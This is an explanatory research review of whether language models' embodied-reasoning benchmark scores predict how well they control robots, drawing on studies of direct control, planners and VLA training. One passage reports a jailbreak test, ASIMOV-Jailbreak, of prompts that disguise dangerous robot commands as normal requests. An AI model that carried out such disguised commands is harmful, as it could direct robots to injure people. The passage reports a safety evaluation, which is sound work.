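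The method of control made a difference of 65 points, much more than Argon's 14-point deficit on AA-Robotics v0.1. Google's coding harness may have suited the robot arm less well than OpenAI's did. RoboColiseum avoids this problem by giving every language model the same harness, but a shared harness can still suit one model better than another, particularly if its developers tuned it for one model. The experiments that removed parts of Agent2Act all used Astra, so the developers may have designed the harness around Astra, though the experiments don't prove it.

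More attempts would reduce the other main source of doubt. Ember-0, a benchmark from the robotics company XDOF, gives an idea of what a more precise test involves. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a model controls a real two-armed robot through 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. XDOF runs six workstations at once and can complete all 480 attempts in a day. People then label the steps, failed grasps and collisions.

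GPT-6 Astra completed 19.6% of its attempts on Ember-0, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% two months later. Each model made 480 attempts, so the standard error of the difference is about three points, and the 21.6-point improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Some tasks need the kind of physical reasoning that ERQA tests, such as pulling a towel to bring a distant soft toy within reach or tilting a tray to roll a ball into a bowl.

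Testing Argon this thoroughly would be difficult. At 52 minutes per attempt, one pass through the eight tasks of AA-Robotics v0.1 takes about seven hours, and 30 passes would take almost nine days of continuous running on one robot arm. Toropov's tests of Astra cost about $5 per attempt, and at that rate the 240 attempts would cost about $1,200.

On RoboColiseum, Argon ran at "medium" reasoning, while Astra, Sol and Opus ran at "high". According to 机器之心's account of the report, Argon responded too slowly at "high" through the API connection the testers used to run so many tasks. Argon finished only four points behind Sol, and extra reasoning might have closed that gap. It would have needed more than nine additional points to overtake Astra or Opus.

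Argon probably reached 87% on ERQA at its highest reasoning setting. If so, it was reasoning less when it came last on RoboColiseum than when it led on ERQA, which makes the comparison unfair as a test of its ability. The comparison is less unfair as a test of usefulness, because a robot has to act in a reasonable time, and a setting that is too slow for a simulator would probably be too slow for a robot in most kitchens.

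## What goes with success when language models control robots

Four or five models are too few to show which abilities matter for controlling a robot. Experiments that change one thing at a time, or compare a dozen or more models, are more informative. They suggest that success depends heavily on which commands the model can use and how well it writes and corrects code. Embodied reasoning helps too, but nobody seems to have measured how closely ERQA scores correlate with success at controlling robots.

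### Google's 2025 experiment

The best evidence that embodied reasoning helps comes from *Gemini Robotics*, the paper that introduced ERQA. In early 2025, it compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with the first Gemini Robotics-ER, a version of Flash with extra training in embodied reasoning. Both models are now outdated, but the comparison is still useful because one was built from the other.

Each model controlled a simulated two-armed robot, the ALOHA 2, by writing code. It could call functions that moved a gripper to a given position or opened and closed it. No other AI model helped it see, so it had to find the objects and choose the grasps itself. In a second version of the test, the team put ten demonstrations in the prompt, and the model wrote a series of gripper positions instead of code. The table gives success rates over 50 attempts per task.

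| Task | Flash, no examples | Robotics-ER, no examples | Flash, ten examples | Robotics-ER, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a banana | 34% | 86% | 94% | 96% |
| Banana in bowl | 54% | 84% | 90% | 96% |
| Mug on plate | 46% | 72% | 36% | 74% |
| Bowl on rack | 24% | 60% | 16% | 36% |
| Pass a banana between arms | 26% | 54% | 94% | 96% |
| Fruit bowl | 4% | 16% | 0% | 4% |
| Put a toy in a box and close it | 0% | 0% | 26% | 54% |
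| **Average** | **27%** | **53%** | **51%** | **65%** |

When given no examples, Robotics-ER succeeded almost twice as often as Flash, a gap of 26 percentage points. Each model made 350 attempts, so the gap is about seven times its standard error. This is good evidence that the extra training improved robot control.

The team also concluded that control without examples was "strongly correlated with better embodied understanding". Comparing two models can't establish that, because any two models that differ on both measures will give a perfect correlation, positive or negative. The paper also gives no ERQA score for Robotics-ER. The gains it reports are on tests of locating things. For example, accuracy at pointing to parts of objects rose from 46.1% to 71.3%, and the score for finding objects in three dimensions rose from 30.7 to 48.3. Robotics-ER had also learned to predict grasps, which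 the robot could use directly. It may have succeeded more often because it chose better places to grip, which ERQA barely tests.

Flash with ten demonstrations did about as well as Robotics-ER with none. Flash's success rate at lifting a banana rose from 34% to 94%. The demonstrations showed it how to move, so its earlier failures probably had little to do with understanding the scene.

Robotics-ER's success at passing a banana between the arms without examples fell from 54% to 30% on a real ALOHA 2. There were only ten real attempts, but the team attributed the drop to imperfect calibration and other noise. Calibration means measuring where the cameras and arms are relative to each other. The robot also failed all nine attempts at folding a dress, mostly because its grasps weren't precise enough.

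### From motor commands to walking directions

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in July, tested twelve models from five companies on a much wider range of robots and ways of controlling them. The models worked on simple balancing problems, played a pinball game, and controlled a simulated humanoid, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. The results depended as much on the robot and the type of control as on the model.

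| What the model controlled | Robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Motor commands, its own control program, or a policy it trained | Unitree G1 humanoid | No model ever got it to stand up from the ground |
| Its own control program | Unitree Go2, four legs | Several models kept it balanced for nearly two seconds |
| Each movement of the gripper | Franka Panda arm | 0% to 5.5% success at kitchen tasks |
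| Speed and direction, with a pretrained policy moving the legs | Unitree Go2 | The best model scored 54 out of 100 across 11 navigation tasks |
| Whether to accept or change a VLA's proposed movements | Franka Panda arm | Every model did far better than when it moved the gripper itself |

The legged robots' results at the lowest level are a best case, because the researchers paused the simulator while the model chose each command. Real-time control would require about 83 commands a second, but the models could produce only one every few seconds.

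The models succeeded more often when they supervised a VLA, but on familiar tasks they all did worse than the VLA alone. Claude Mythos Preview, the best model overall, did worse on those tasks than two older Claude models because it overrode the VLA too often. Its corrections helped on three new tasks that the VLA could never complete alone.

Berman and colleagues describe Gemini 3.1 as the best model they tested at answering questions about images, which is the kind of task in ERQA, yet Mythos Preview had the highest overall robotics score. Gemini 3.1 wrote control programs for the four-legged robot that were about as good as the best, but it was far behind when it had to drive the motors directly. In October, Argon similarly placed first on image questions and lower on robots. The study doesn't give the image-question scores, though, and Anthropic was testing its own models against rivals.

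The models also received visual aids. Depth maps and outlines around objects made little difference to how well they controlled the arm. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could move a cursor across the gripper camera's image to find out what was at a given point and how far away it was. A compass reading also helped every model steer the four-legged robot. The models seem to have needed usable measurements more than another view of the scene, and ERQA's questions rarely ask for measurements.

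More reasoning also had less effect on the robot tasks than on ERQA, where all five models tested in 2025 scored higher when they reasoned first. On most of the robot tasks, a larger reasoning budget changed little, and sometimes it made the results worse. There were exceptions, such as Mythos Preview's navigation score, which varied by nearly 14 points with the reasoning setting.

Scene understanding still matters. When the researchers moved to a real Go2, the failures were mainly visual and spatial. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that a small rubbish bin was safely off to the left, then walked the robot into it and dragged it along for a couple of metres. No model could complete a loop of the office corridors. Better spatial reasoning would probably have prevented many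 of these mistakes, though it wouldn't have helped a model balance a humanoid.

### What happens without ready-made commands

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model that writes code for a robot depends on the functions that engineers provide. The team, from Nvidia, Berkeley, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, had twelve models write programs for seven simulated tasks, including lifting a cube, inserting a peg and passing an object between two arms. The models included Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and each model made 100 attempts per task in each setting.

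In the easiest setting, a model could call high-level functions, such as one that returns a suitable grasp for a named object, and the simulator supplied exact positions. The team then made the task harder in three stages:

- The functions had to work from camera images instead of exact positions.
- Low-level functions replaced the high-level ones. The model had to outline the object in the image, work out its position in space, plan a grasp and calculate the joint angles.
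- The team removed the examples of how to use the low-level functions.

Average success fell at every stage. The functions and the task stayed the same at the first stage, so the fall there shows that accurate vision matters. The later falls show how much of the earlier success came from the engineers' work. Crashes explain only some of the decline. Other programs ran properly but didn't complete the task.

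Seven of the researchers wrote their own programs with the same functions and reached 88.5% on average. No model matched them when given a single attempt and no high-level functions. But the comparison favours the humans, who could test and fix their programs for as long as they liked. The simplest tasks took them less than a day, while inserting the peg and passing an object between arms took two to three weeks each.

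Most models improved when they were given their program's output and error messages and could try again. Adding camera images to this text feedback made the results worse. Fu and colleagues suggest that models rarely learn to combine programming with pictures of a robot at work. If so, a model could answer questions about an image well and still use the same image poorly when writing code.

The best results came when a separate VLM described the scene in words and then reported what had changed after each attempt. This uses embodied reasoning directly, and the VLM's questions about the scene resemble ERQA's. With this feedback and only low-level functions, Gemini 3 Pro did better than it had in a single attempt with high-level functions.

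The team then used more computation in a system called CaP-Agent0. At each step, the system drafted nine programs and combined them into one. It also reused nine helper functions from earlier successful programs. It matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks, without further training of the models.

Much of the gain came from recovering after mistakes. In another test, a simulated humanoid on wheels had to find a soda can and pick it up from the floor. With a single low-level program, the robot reached the can in 52% of 25 attempts and picked it up in 32%. CaP-Agent0 raised those figures to 84% and 72%. If the robot knocked the can over, CaP-Agent0 planned a new grasp.

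Finding an object is still often easier than gripping it. CaP-Agent0 reached a radio on a table in 80% of attempts but picked it up in 56%. *MobiAgent* (2026), a paper on a competing system, found a wider gap when it tested CaP-X on a radio task. The robot reached the radio in all ten attempts and grasped it in two.

CaP-X also tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small programming model that takes only text, so it could only guess at ERQA's questions from their wording. At first it made basic mistakes, such as moving the gripper to where a cube should go and opening it without having picked up the cube. CaP-X then trained the model by trial and error in simulation. On a real arm, its success rate rose from 24% to 84% at lifting a cube and from 12% to 76% at stacking one cube on another.

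This means that the model writing the program doesn't always have to supply visual understanding. It doesn't mean that robots can do without it, because separate vision software found the cubes and the tasks were simple. More recently, EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) described a two-armed robot that ran programs developed with Claude Opus 5.5. It succeeded in 92.1% of real attempts at eight tasks, with no language model involved once the programs were finished.

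### The correlation with coding

If robot control depends on writing good programs, models that code better should also control robots better. Playground tested this with 21 language models on its Robot Intelligence Index and found a rank correlation of 0.81 between their average results on 13 coding benchmarks and their robot ratings.

That correlation is strong, and with 21 models, chance isn't a plausible explanation. The 95% interval is roughly 0.6 to 0.9. But the correlation doesn't show that coding skill causes success with robots. Newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so many other benchmarks, including ERQA, would probably correlate with the robot ratings too.

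The ratings work like chess ratings. A model rated D points above another has odds of 10^(D/400) to 1 of getting the higher score on the same robot benchmark. A 100-point lead means odds of about 1.8 to 1, and a 400-point lead means 10 to 1. The ratings compare models with each other, so a high rating doesn't mean a model completes most tasks.

The newest leaders do much better than their coding scores predict. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above the trend for models released before October, which multiplies its odds by about nine. Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above it, which multiplies them by about three. Comparing successive models from the same company makes the same point:

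| Upgrade | Average coding percentile | Rise in robot rating | Odds that the newer model scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 79 to 86 | 317 points | 6.2 to 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon | 64 to 84 | 70 points | 1.5 to 1 |

Google's model improved much more at coding than at controlling robots. At odds of 1.5 to 1, Carbon would score higher than Argon on about 60% of robot benchmarks, so developers who were moved from Argon to Carbon in December should expect only a modest improvement in robot control.

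Playground believes AI companies have begun to train their models specifically for robots, but acknowledges that public results can't confirm this. General ability doesn't seem to explain the gap. When Playground also accounted for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, GPT-6.2 Astra was still 362 points above the trend and Fable 5.2 was 186 above it. But that index wouldn't capture a difference in embodied reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new version in October that covers office work, coding, science and general knowledge, with no test of physical scenes.

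Better spatial reasoning could therefore be part of the explanation. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, recounts that the first GPT-6 Astra stood out for its three-dimensional models of objects such as a car transmission, which raised the question of whether it could also control robots. An OpenAI employee then connected it to a cheap robot arm, and after five tries the model produced an impressive painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. This is only an anecdote, and making such three-dimensional models also takes technical skill with software, but it suggests that coding and spatial ability may have improved together.

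Playground offers to evaluate developers' models, so it benefits when people take its index seriously and believe that robots are improving quickly. Its projections deserve more caution than its correlation. On the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses real robots, the best language model fully completes about one in ten. Counting failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model use, or roughly three minutes and $12 per attempt.

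Playground projects that the best model would complete about nine in ten of these tasks within a year if progress continued at the pace since September, which is based on three months of results. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter.

### What control needs besides reasoning

A model can answer ERQA questions well and still fail with a robot. Suppose it correctly identifies a mug and its handle. To pick up the mug, it then has to turn a point in the image into a position in the room. In the programs from CaP-X, the sideways distance is the point's offset from the centre of the image, multiplied by its depth and divided by the camera's focal length. If the software's record of the camera's angle is wrong by one degree, the calculated position of an object a metre away will be off by 1.7 centimetres, and the gripper could miss the handle.

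Checks can catch such errors. According to 新智元, when RoboColiseum removed the harness's check of how positions in the camera image matched positions in space, the robot began repeatedly grasping and dropping objects.

The program also has to run, do things in the right order and then check whether the grasp worked. In one CaP-X example, the program tried to lift a cube and then measured its height. If the cube wasn't at least 15 centimetres up, the program opened the gripper, moved the arm out of the way, took a new picture and tried again.

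Retrying failed movements can raise a robot's success rate more than improving the model's understanding of the scene. Suppose that a model understands the scene in 87% of tasks and that, when it does, the robot completes the movement half the time. The robot will then succeed in about 44% of tasks, and perfect understanding would raise that only to 50%. If the model instead detected each failed movement and the robot could try up to three times in total, it would succeed in about 76% of tasks with no improvement in the model's understanding.

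These numbers are only an illustration, and an ERQA score isn't the probability that a model will understand a robot's surroundings. Understanding could be the main problem for a much weaker model. But as ERQA scores approach 90%, there is probably more room for improvement in calibration, writing working code, checking and recovery, none of which ERQA measures.

### The missing correlation for ERQA

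Nobody appears to have published a correlation between ERQA scores and success at robot control across many models. Playground compared its ratings with coding and general ability but not with ERQA. The published ERQA scores come from settings too different to use for that comparison.

Someone could run all 21 of Playground's language models on ERQA under the same conditions, which would take 8,400 answers. With 21 models, a rank correlation above about 0.44 between ERQA scores and success at controlling robots would be statistically significant, and the correlation would probably be that high.

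It would be more useful to test whether ERQA predicts robot control among models that are equally good at coding. A partial correlation estimates this. Coding has a correlation of 0.81 with the robot ratings, so if ERQA's correlation is r with the robot ratings and c with coding, the partial correlation is (r − 0.81c)/√((1 − c²)(1 − 0.81²)).

If r were 0.7 and c were 0.8, ERQA would seem to predict robot control well, but the partial correlation would be only about 0.15, so ERQA would add little to the coding scores. If c were 0.5 instead, the partial correlation would be about 0.58, and ERQA would be measuring something useful that coding benchmarks miss.

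## Whether better reasoning scores make better planners and better trained robot models

Argon's published robot results mostly come from direct control. Embodied reasoning could matter more in the other two uses, where the model plans for a VLA or provides the starting weights for training one. Google's experiments show a large benefit from using a model specialised in embodied reasoning as the planner, but they don't show that ERQA measures the abilities responsible. The evidence is weaker for starting weights, and a VLM that answers more questions correctly often doesn't produce a better robot.

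### How a planner works with a VLA

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team's paper on its second generation of models, illustrates the division of work with the request "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London". The planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, looks up the travel itinerary and the weather forecast with the user's permission and decides which clothes to take. It then writes a rough plan and sends the VLA one instruction at a time, such as to pack the rain jacket.

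The VLA splits the instruction into steps of a few seconds each, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, and produces the movements. Meanwhile, the planner checks the camera images and can change the plan if the jacket falls on the floor.

Checking whether a robot has succeeded can require several cameras. In one of the team's examples, a robot has to put a packet of biscuits on a shelf next to a blue bowl, and no single camera shows enough to tell whether it has done so. The check also has to be quick. In its real-time test, the team queried each model five times a second on recorded robot attempts and used the latest answer that had arrived. A slow model could therefore be marked wrong even when it was right about the image it saw, because the scene had changed by the time it answered.

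### Changing the planner and keeping the VLA

The team tested three systems on real robots: the VLA alone, with its ability to reason in words switched on; the same VLA with Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner; and the same VLA with ER 1.5 as planner. The last two differ only in the planner, so comparing them gives the most direct evidence on whether embodied reasoning helps with planning. The team alternated between the systems on the same robot so that changes in lighting or a worn gripper would affect all three.

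In four of the eight tasks, an ALOHA robot sorted rubbish, restored a desk to its earlier arrangement, packed a suitcase, and put blocks in a drawer, which took nine steps. In the other four, a two-armed Franka robot swapped two objects, emptied a shelf, collected the ingredients for a mushroom risotto, and picked out the food that a vegetarian with a nut allergy couldn't eat. Three of the tasks required a web search, and two required the planner to remember how the scene had looked at the start.

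The VLA alone reached progress scores of up to 44%. With ER 1.5 as planner, the scores were often near 80%, and on the more complex tasks they were nearly double those with Flash. Progress scores give partial credit. In the risotto task, for example, the mushrooms, the rice and the stock cubes each count for a quarter of the score, and the last quarter is for not doing anything unrelated, so a robot that never moves would get 25% if the rule is read literally.

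The team also sorted the failures by cause:

| Cause of failure | Flash as planner | ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or wrong instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA unable to carry out the step | 13% | 9% |
| **Total** | **44.5%** | **22%** |

Better planning accounts for almost three-quarters of the improvement. The VLA's own failures also fell, although the VLA was the same. ER 1.5 may have given it clearer or easier instructions, or the difference may be chance.

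If these are failure rates per step, as the paper's label "subtask failure modes" suggests, they compound over a long task. A robot that fails 22% of its steps and can't retry would complete a nine-step task about 11% of the time. Even with a perfect planner, the VLA's 9% failure rate would limit it to about 43%. In practice the planner can retry a failed step, so real completion rates should be higher.

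ER 1.5 also scored higher than Flash on ERQA, 54.8% to 47.5%, a difference of about 29 questions. But the team had trained ER 1.5 specifically to plan tasks and estimate progress, which may have helped more than whatever ERQA measures. ER 1.5 led only slightly on question-answering benchmarks overall, 66.5 to 62.7. It led by much more on pointing tests, 52.6 to 39.7, but the planner sends the VLA instructions in words, so it isn't clear that better pointing made the difference.

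Testing more planners would have helped to separate these explanations. In the team's own tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.0% on ERQA and GPT-5 scored 59.0%, both higher than ER 1.5, but the team didn't try either as a planner. If they had planned worse than ER 1.5, that would have been good evidence that the special training mattered more than the score. Testing ER 1.5 without its reasoning step would also have been useful, because in that form it scored 47.0% on ERQA, about the same as Flash.

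### Planners since 2025

In July 2026, Google compared planners again and reported that Gemini Robotics-ER 2 directed tools better than ER 1.6 in three settings: with a VLA on a real robot, with a VLA in simulation, and with a person operating the robot by remote control. The third setting tests the planner well because a skilled operator rarely drops things, so failures are more likely to come from the planner's instructions.

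ER 2 also led the models in Google's comparison on ERQA, so planning and ERQA scores again improved together. But Google had also improved the model's video understanding and speed, and either could explain the better planning. Speed matters more in longer tasks, and Parada describes ER 2 as handling tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. If a robot made 200 decisions, each with a 1% chance of an error it couldn't correct, it would finish only about 13% of the time. As in direct control, recovering from mistakes may matter more than a few extra ERQA points.

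*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google's newest VLA on 10 November. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, Google tested it on more than 200 real tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. The VLA, not the planner, raised success rates by 30% to 100% over the previous baseline, depending on the type of task, and made the robot work 20% to 30% faster.

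Google also tried the planner and the VLA together on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. The Gemini Robotics-ER model kept track of the work, version 2.5 of the VLA moved the arms and hands, and the robot succeeded 96% of the time. Google didn't disclose the number of attempts. The 95% interval would be roughly 87% to 99% with 50 attempts and about 94% to 97% with 500. The pilot didn't compare the ER model with another planner, so it can't show how much the ER model contributed.

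The same release includes a rare direct comparison between Argon and ER 2. Google tested both with ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred prompts that disguise dangerous robot commands as normal requests. 凤凰网 reports that Argon resisted 99.5% of them and ER 2 resisted 82%. A planner needs to resist such prompts because it decides which requests to pass on to the VLA. But ERQA doesn't test this ability, and the result doesn't show that Argon would plan a long task better than ER 2.

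### How a VLM becomes a VLA

The third use starts with a VLM's weights and continues training on robot data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, designed a deliberately simple way to do this, so that they could compare different VLMs fairly:

1. The VLM receives a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up cube", in the format it is used to.
2. An extra input, called an action query, goes at the end. It has no meaning at first, but training turns it into a place where the network gathers what it needs to choose a movement.
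3. A small added network converts the VLM's output at that position into the next few robot movements. It makes up less than 1% of the weights.
4. Training compares these movements with those in a recorded demonstration and adjusts all the weights to reduce the difference.

Training minimises roughly ‖a − â‖² + BCE(g, ĝ), where a is the demonstrated change in the gripper's position and â is the predicted one. The first term grows with the distance between them. The second, binary cross-entropy, penalises wrong predictions about whether the gripper should be open or closed (g). In practice, the team used a variant of the first term that is less sensitive to large errors.

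This formula doesn't reward the network for answering questions, so the network keeps its knowledge of mugs and handles only as far as that knowledge helps to predict movements or happens not to interfere. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during new training catastrophic forgetting. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who created the ERIQ benchmark, a VLM's score on ERIQ fell from 58.6% to 0% after training on movements alone. Random guesses would have earned some marks on multiple-choice questions, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

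Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing ordinary data into the robot training. Google trained the Gemini Robotics 1.5 VLA on text, images and video from the internet as well as robot recordings, and the model can still write short thoughts between movements. When a water bottle slipped from a humanoid's right hand and landed near its left, the next thought the model wrote was to pick up the bottle with the left hand.

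Even without such precautions, much useful knowledge survives. Zhang and colleagues retrained three of their networks from random weights on the same robot data. On one simulator, the average number of tasks that Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed in a row fell from 4.06 out of five to 1.77. On another, its success rate fell from 46.8% to 18.2%. The other two networks' scores fell as much or more. Starting from a VLM clearly helps, but these results don't show that a better VLM helps more.

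### Nine starting models on three simulators

The team turned nine open VLMs into VLAs and tested them in three simulators. Six were from Alibaba's Qwen series, two were Google's PaliGemma models, and the last was Kosmos-2, an older model that specialises in locating objects. The team calculated the correlation between each VLM's score on general benchmarks and the success of the resulting robot model.

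| Simulator | Robot tasks | What is new in the test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvin | Up to five tabletop tasks in a row | A scene with different colours and layout | 0.84 |
| SimplerEnv | Moving a carrot, an aubergine or a spoon, and stacking cubes | Simulated images, after training on real ones | −0.36 |
| Libero | Ten long tabletop tasks | Starting positions | −0.19 |

With nine models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant, and only the Calvin result is. The two negative correlations are too weak to show that better VLMs make worse robots. The 95% interval for SimplerEnv runs from about −0.83 to 0.40, which includes moderate positive correlations.

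The SimplerEnv measurements are also noisy. Each model made 96 attempts, which gives a standard error of three to four points, and all nine success rates were between 44.8% and 60.4%. Chance could explain much of the models' ranking, and this noise tends to weaken any correlation. Calvin is much more precise because it tests each model on 1,000 sequences of tasks.

But the Calvin correlation has its own weakness, because the VLM score for the Qwen models is an average of 18 benchmarks, only one of which is ERQA. The other three models had results on only a few of these tests, so the team used those results and lowered the scores to allow for the models' narrower abilities. These three also came last on Calvin, so the adjustment probably made the correlation stronger. Among the Qwen models, the smallest, with about two billion weights, did best on Calvin, ahead of one with about 30 billion.

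A second experiment is more relevant to ERQA. The team gave two Qwen2.5-VL models extra training in embodied skills before turning them into VLAs. One dataset, Robo2VLM, has 667,000 questions about real robot recordings. In one, the model must choose which coloured arrow shows where the robot will move next and reply with only a letter, much as in ERQA. Training on this dataset raised the model's performance on Robo2VLM's own test by 60%, but its Calvin result fell from 3.86 to 3.76. None of the seven kinds of extra training improved the Calvin result. The losses were at most 0.18 of a task, so the training probably made little difference.

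The team traced the problem to the vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns an image into numbers for the rest of the network. When they kept the encoder fixed during robot training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's Calvin result fell from 4.06 to 2.82, and PaliGemma's from 3.51 to 0.50. Keeping the word representations fixed changed very little.

One possible reason is that simulated images look unlike the photographs a VLM has learned from. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict robot movements from real photographs, then turned it into a VLA with the vision encoder fixed. When only the language part had learned from the movements, the robot succeeded 28.0% of the time, about the same as the 27.6% without this training. When the vision encoder had learned too, success rose to 45.7%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that robot control needs different visual information from question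 answering. To pick up a mug by its handle, for example, a robot needs to detect exactly how the handle is turned, which is irrelevant to whether the mug is left of a plate.

### Questions about the robot's own scenes

In *Vlaser*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a kind of question training that did help. They prepared several versions of InternVL3-2B, a small VLM, then trained each to control simulated robots. One version had first learned from general questions about objects, space and planning, and another from questions about images of the same robots and surroundings as in the tests.

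| Question training before robot training | WidowX arm | Google robot, standard scenes | Google robot, varied scenes | Two-armed robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 64.0% | 54.7% | 55.8% |
| General questions | 43.2% | 68.7% | 51.3% | 54.5% |
| Questions about the robot's own scenes | 65.1% | 76.2% | 59.0% | 67.5% |

General questions had little consistent effect, but questions about the robot's own scenes raised success in every column. Yang and colleagues concluded that there is "no positive correlation" between common embodied reasoning benchmarks and this kind of robot control. They attribute this to viewpoint, since a robot's camera captures scenes from positions that are rare in internet pictures.

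The type of question used in training made little difference. On the WidowX arm, the model succeeded 62.6% of the time after training on general and planning questions about the robot's scenes, 60.8% after spatial questions and 62.0% after questions about locating things. If better reasoning had caused the improvement, some kinds of reasoning should have helped more than others. The model more likely benefited from getting used to the images.

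The experiment is weaker evidence against ERQA than the conclusion suggests. The Vlaser training raised the small model's average on 12 benchmarks from 15.2 to 45.3, but its ERQA score rose from 31.5% to 35.8%, or 17 more correct answers. Most of the gain was on tests of pointing, spatial measurement and simulated household tasks. The study therefore shows that a model can improve a lot on those benchmarks without becoming a much better VLA. The ERQA gain was too small to show how a large one would affect VLA performance.

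### The case for a positive relationship

Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They report a "strong positive correlation" between ERIQ scores and the performance of VLAs, and call reasoning a primary driver of a robot's ability to cope with new situations. Their main evidence is a comparison of five training recipes for one small VLM. Every recipe ended with training on the same 1,200 robot recordings. In the test, which was run in simulation, the robot had to pick up an object that the instruction identified by name, position or colour. The table averages the results across the three types of instruction.

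| Earlier training | Questions in the final training | ERIQ score after earlier training | Approached the right object | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 58.6% | 15% | 4% |
| Questions | No | 82.7% | 23% | 2% |
| Movements | No | 0.0% | 51% | 13% |
| Questions and movements | No | 80.4% | 73% | 12% |
| Questions and movements | Yes | 80.4% | 75% | 27% |

The correlation between ERIQ score and task completion is weak in these results, at about 0.04 across the five rows. The version with the best ERIQ score completed the fewest tasks, and the one that scored zero completed several times as many. That version scored zero because it could no longer answer questions, but without it, the correlation across the other four is still only about 0.38.

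Comparing individual rows is more useful. With questions added to the earlier movement training, the robot approached the right object in 73% of attempts, up from 51%, but completed no more tasks. Adding questions to the final training as well more than doubled task completion, to 27%. So training on questions can help a VLA, especially in understanding which object the user means, but only alongside training on movements.

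Tests on a real robot, the AgiBot G1, showed the same division between understanding and movement. One existing VLA, π0-FAST, was good at approaching the right object but often failed to grasp it because it didn't represent movements precisely enough. Others, including π0.5, grasped well but went for the wrong object more often when the objects or colours were new. Liu and colleagues' model did well at both. But these models differ in how they produce movements as well as in how they reason, and the tests don't compare robot results with ERIQ scores, so they can't establish the correlation either.

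### Why the studies disagree

All three comparisons of training took place in simulation, so the difference between simulated and real robots can't explain the disagreement. It is unclear whether their results would hold on real robots. The Gemini Robotics Team found that models ranked in much the same order in its own simulator as on real robots, but only after the team carefully matched the look and physics of the simulated scenes to the real ones.

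Whether the scene is new to the robot is a better explanation. General VLM scores correlated with success on Calvin, where the robot worked in a scene it hadn't trained in, but not on Libero, where mainly the starting positions changed. In familiar surroundings, a VLA can do well by copying its demonstrations, and broad knowledge adds little. ERIQ's evidence also fits, since question training mainly helped with finding the object the user had asked for. SimplerEnv fits less well because the correlation was slightly negative even though its images were new to the models, but its results are also the noisiest.

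Training a VLM on questions about images from the robot's own camera can also help, though it didn't in every study. One of Zhang and colleagues' datasets in *VLM4VLA* used questions about images from robot recordings, including Calvin's training scenes, and it didn't help. Yang and colleagues' similar questions raised success on the WidowX arm by 23 points. The results may differ because of how the robot models were trained. Zhang and colleagues let the vision encoder keep learning during robot training, so it could adapt to the robot's images anyway. Yang and colleagues describe training a separate network for movements, which suggests that the original VLM changed less and had to be familiar with the images beforehand. Zhang and colleagues' test with Qwen3-VL-4B supports this explanation. Earlier training on movements, with the vision encoder included, added 18 points when they later kept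 the encoder fixed, but only three when they let it learn.

The largest gap in the evidence is that all these studies used models that score poorly on ERQA. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 35.3% and the 7B version 39.3%, close to what guessing might achieve. That difference of 16 questions may reflect little real difference in embodied reasoning, so it is unlikely to predict much about a robot's performance. No published study has compared a VLA built from a model that scores around 50% on ERQA with one built from a model that scores close to 90%. Google could run that comparison by training Argon and an older Gemini model on the same robot data.
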